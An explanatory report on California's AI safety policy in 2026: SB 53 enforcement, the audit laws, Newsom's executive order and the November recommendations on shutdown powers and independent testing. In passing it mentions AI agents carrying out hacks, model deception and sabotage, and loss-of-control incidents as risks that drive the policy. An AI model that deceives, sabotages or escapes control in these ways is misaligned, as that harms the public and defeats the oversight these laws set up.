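SB 53 had already been tested before the hack. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI had rated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), the Midas Project said that this rating required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

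SB 53, the transparency law, made this a possible violation of state law rather than an argument about a voluntary promise. However, the company had written the rule and was now interpreting it, and the law gives no outside body the job of checking.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which had handled SB 53 twice. She said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public will learn a little more in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of the incident reports it has reviewed.

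The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report by thirteen writers, is more favourable. It calls SB 53 "a critical first step" meant to produce evidence for later policy. By that standard the law has had some success, since New York and Illinois have copied its approach. But the report also says California needs to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can automate AI research. Legislators had cut back the bill's provisions on outside evaluation and incident reporting more than any others in September 2025.

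The report is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, and it describes the law generously in places. It says that the approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim, although SB 53 itself requires no independent verification. Some of its contributors were close to the subject, which doesn't make the report wrong but does mean it isn't an outside assessment. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic, another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project who had opposed SB 1047, has moved to OpenAI.

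### The audit laws and Newsom's order

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI audits. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organisations to review AI models for safety risks. Developers can choose whether to use them. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and reporting from 2029.

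Neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit, but they do address the 2025 complaint that the auditing industry was not ready. Newsom called the certification scheme the first in the nation, while WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

On 18 September Newsom went further and issued an executive order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It set deadlines in 2027 for putting the new audit laws into practice and told the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on four possible changes to state law:

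- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- having such organisations verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

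The last of these would close the gap that the hack had exposed. The order did not change the rules for developers, since it called only for an assessment of whether the four ideas were feasible and likely to work. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) pointed out that some of the ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed, and connected his "change of tune" to public alarm. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Newsom is also a likely candidate for president in 2028.

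Newsom released the recommendations in Washington on 18 November. The table compares them with the vetoed bill and the laws in place by the end of September, using the summary in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 and the 2026 audit laws | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
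| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Voluntary | Compulsory independent testing in training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement | The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | If the risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | Mostly after death or injury | Expanded |
| Safety standards | Reasonable care | The company's own framework | Baseline standards for all AI developers |
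| AI that designs its own successor | No specific rule | No specific rule | State power to cap it |

In most of these rows, the recommendations are stronger than SB 1047, which Newsom had rejected as too stringent. SB 1047 would have left developers in control of the emergency switch, for example, while the new plan would let the state order its use. Newsom can claim some consistency, because he had complained in 2024 that SB 1047 lacked evidence and ignored smaller models, and by 2026 he had real incidents to cite and a plan that covered every AI developer. But such a broad plan could bring back the fight over startups, which SB 53 had mostly avoided.

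### Who supported the 2026 measures?

There is much less evidence about who supported or opposed the executive order than there was for SB 1047 and SB 53. An executive order does not pass through a committee, so there is no register of supporters and opponents. Four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, agreed to advise on the order. They praised it in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), but a governor's press release is unlikely to include criticism.

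WilmerHale's summary lists no supporters or opponents of SB 813 or AB 1405. Even a list of supporters would be hard to interpret, because a company that dislikes compulsory audits could still support voluntary ones.

Safety advocates backed the November recommendations, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Some critics wanted the recommendations to go further. The recommendations would let the state cap automated AI research once it created a material risk of catastrophe, but advised against an immediate cap. A grassroots campaign, AI Special Session, wants the cap now. Moses expects AI companies to resist any government power to shut down their models, but thinks a version of it will pass anyway.

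Newsom and OpenAI have clearly changed their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and tried to soften California's rules in 2025, then asked for stronger ones after the hack. Hugging Face has also shifted, at least in emphasis. In 2024 it joined Mozilla and EleutherAI in warning Wiener about the burden on open-source developers. On 3 August 2026 its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, The Next Web reported. OpenAI made its own request more than two weeks later. Delangue's demand does not show that Hugging Face now accepts the rest of SB 1047, because a disclosure rule would not stop anyone from publishing a model.

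Other positions have changed little. Encode wanted mandatory audits in 2024 and still does. Lofgren and Khanna say they do not regret signing the congressional letter against SB 1047. The clearest comparison outside frontier AI is SB 947, a 2026 bill to stop employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, and Newsom signed it. The two organisations had also disagreed about both of Wiener's bills.

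The companies' requests for regulation may not mean that the industry as a whole now supports rules like those in SB 1047. In late September, less than two weeks after Newsom's order, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. Its summary does not name the executives, so it doesn't show whether any company asked for regulation in Sacramento and self-regulation in Washington.

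So far there is stronger evidence of a change in the agenda than in the alliances. At the end of 2025, California's law included neither emergency shutdowns nor compulsory audits, but a year later the outgoing governor was promoting both and his successor was promising legislation. Most of the groups that fought over them in 2024 have not yet had to take a position on a new bill.

In late November, Newsom said he was "ready to go" on new AI laws but wanted the support of legislative leaders before calling a special session (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). A few days later, with Becerra due to take office in January, Newsom announced plans for another executive order to prepare state agencies for AI rules that the legislature has not passed (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).
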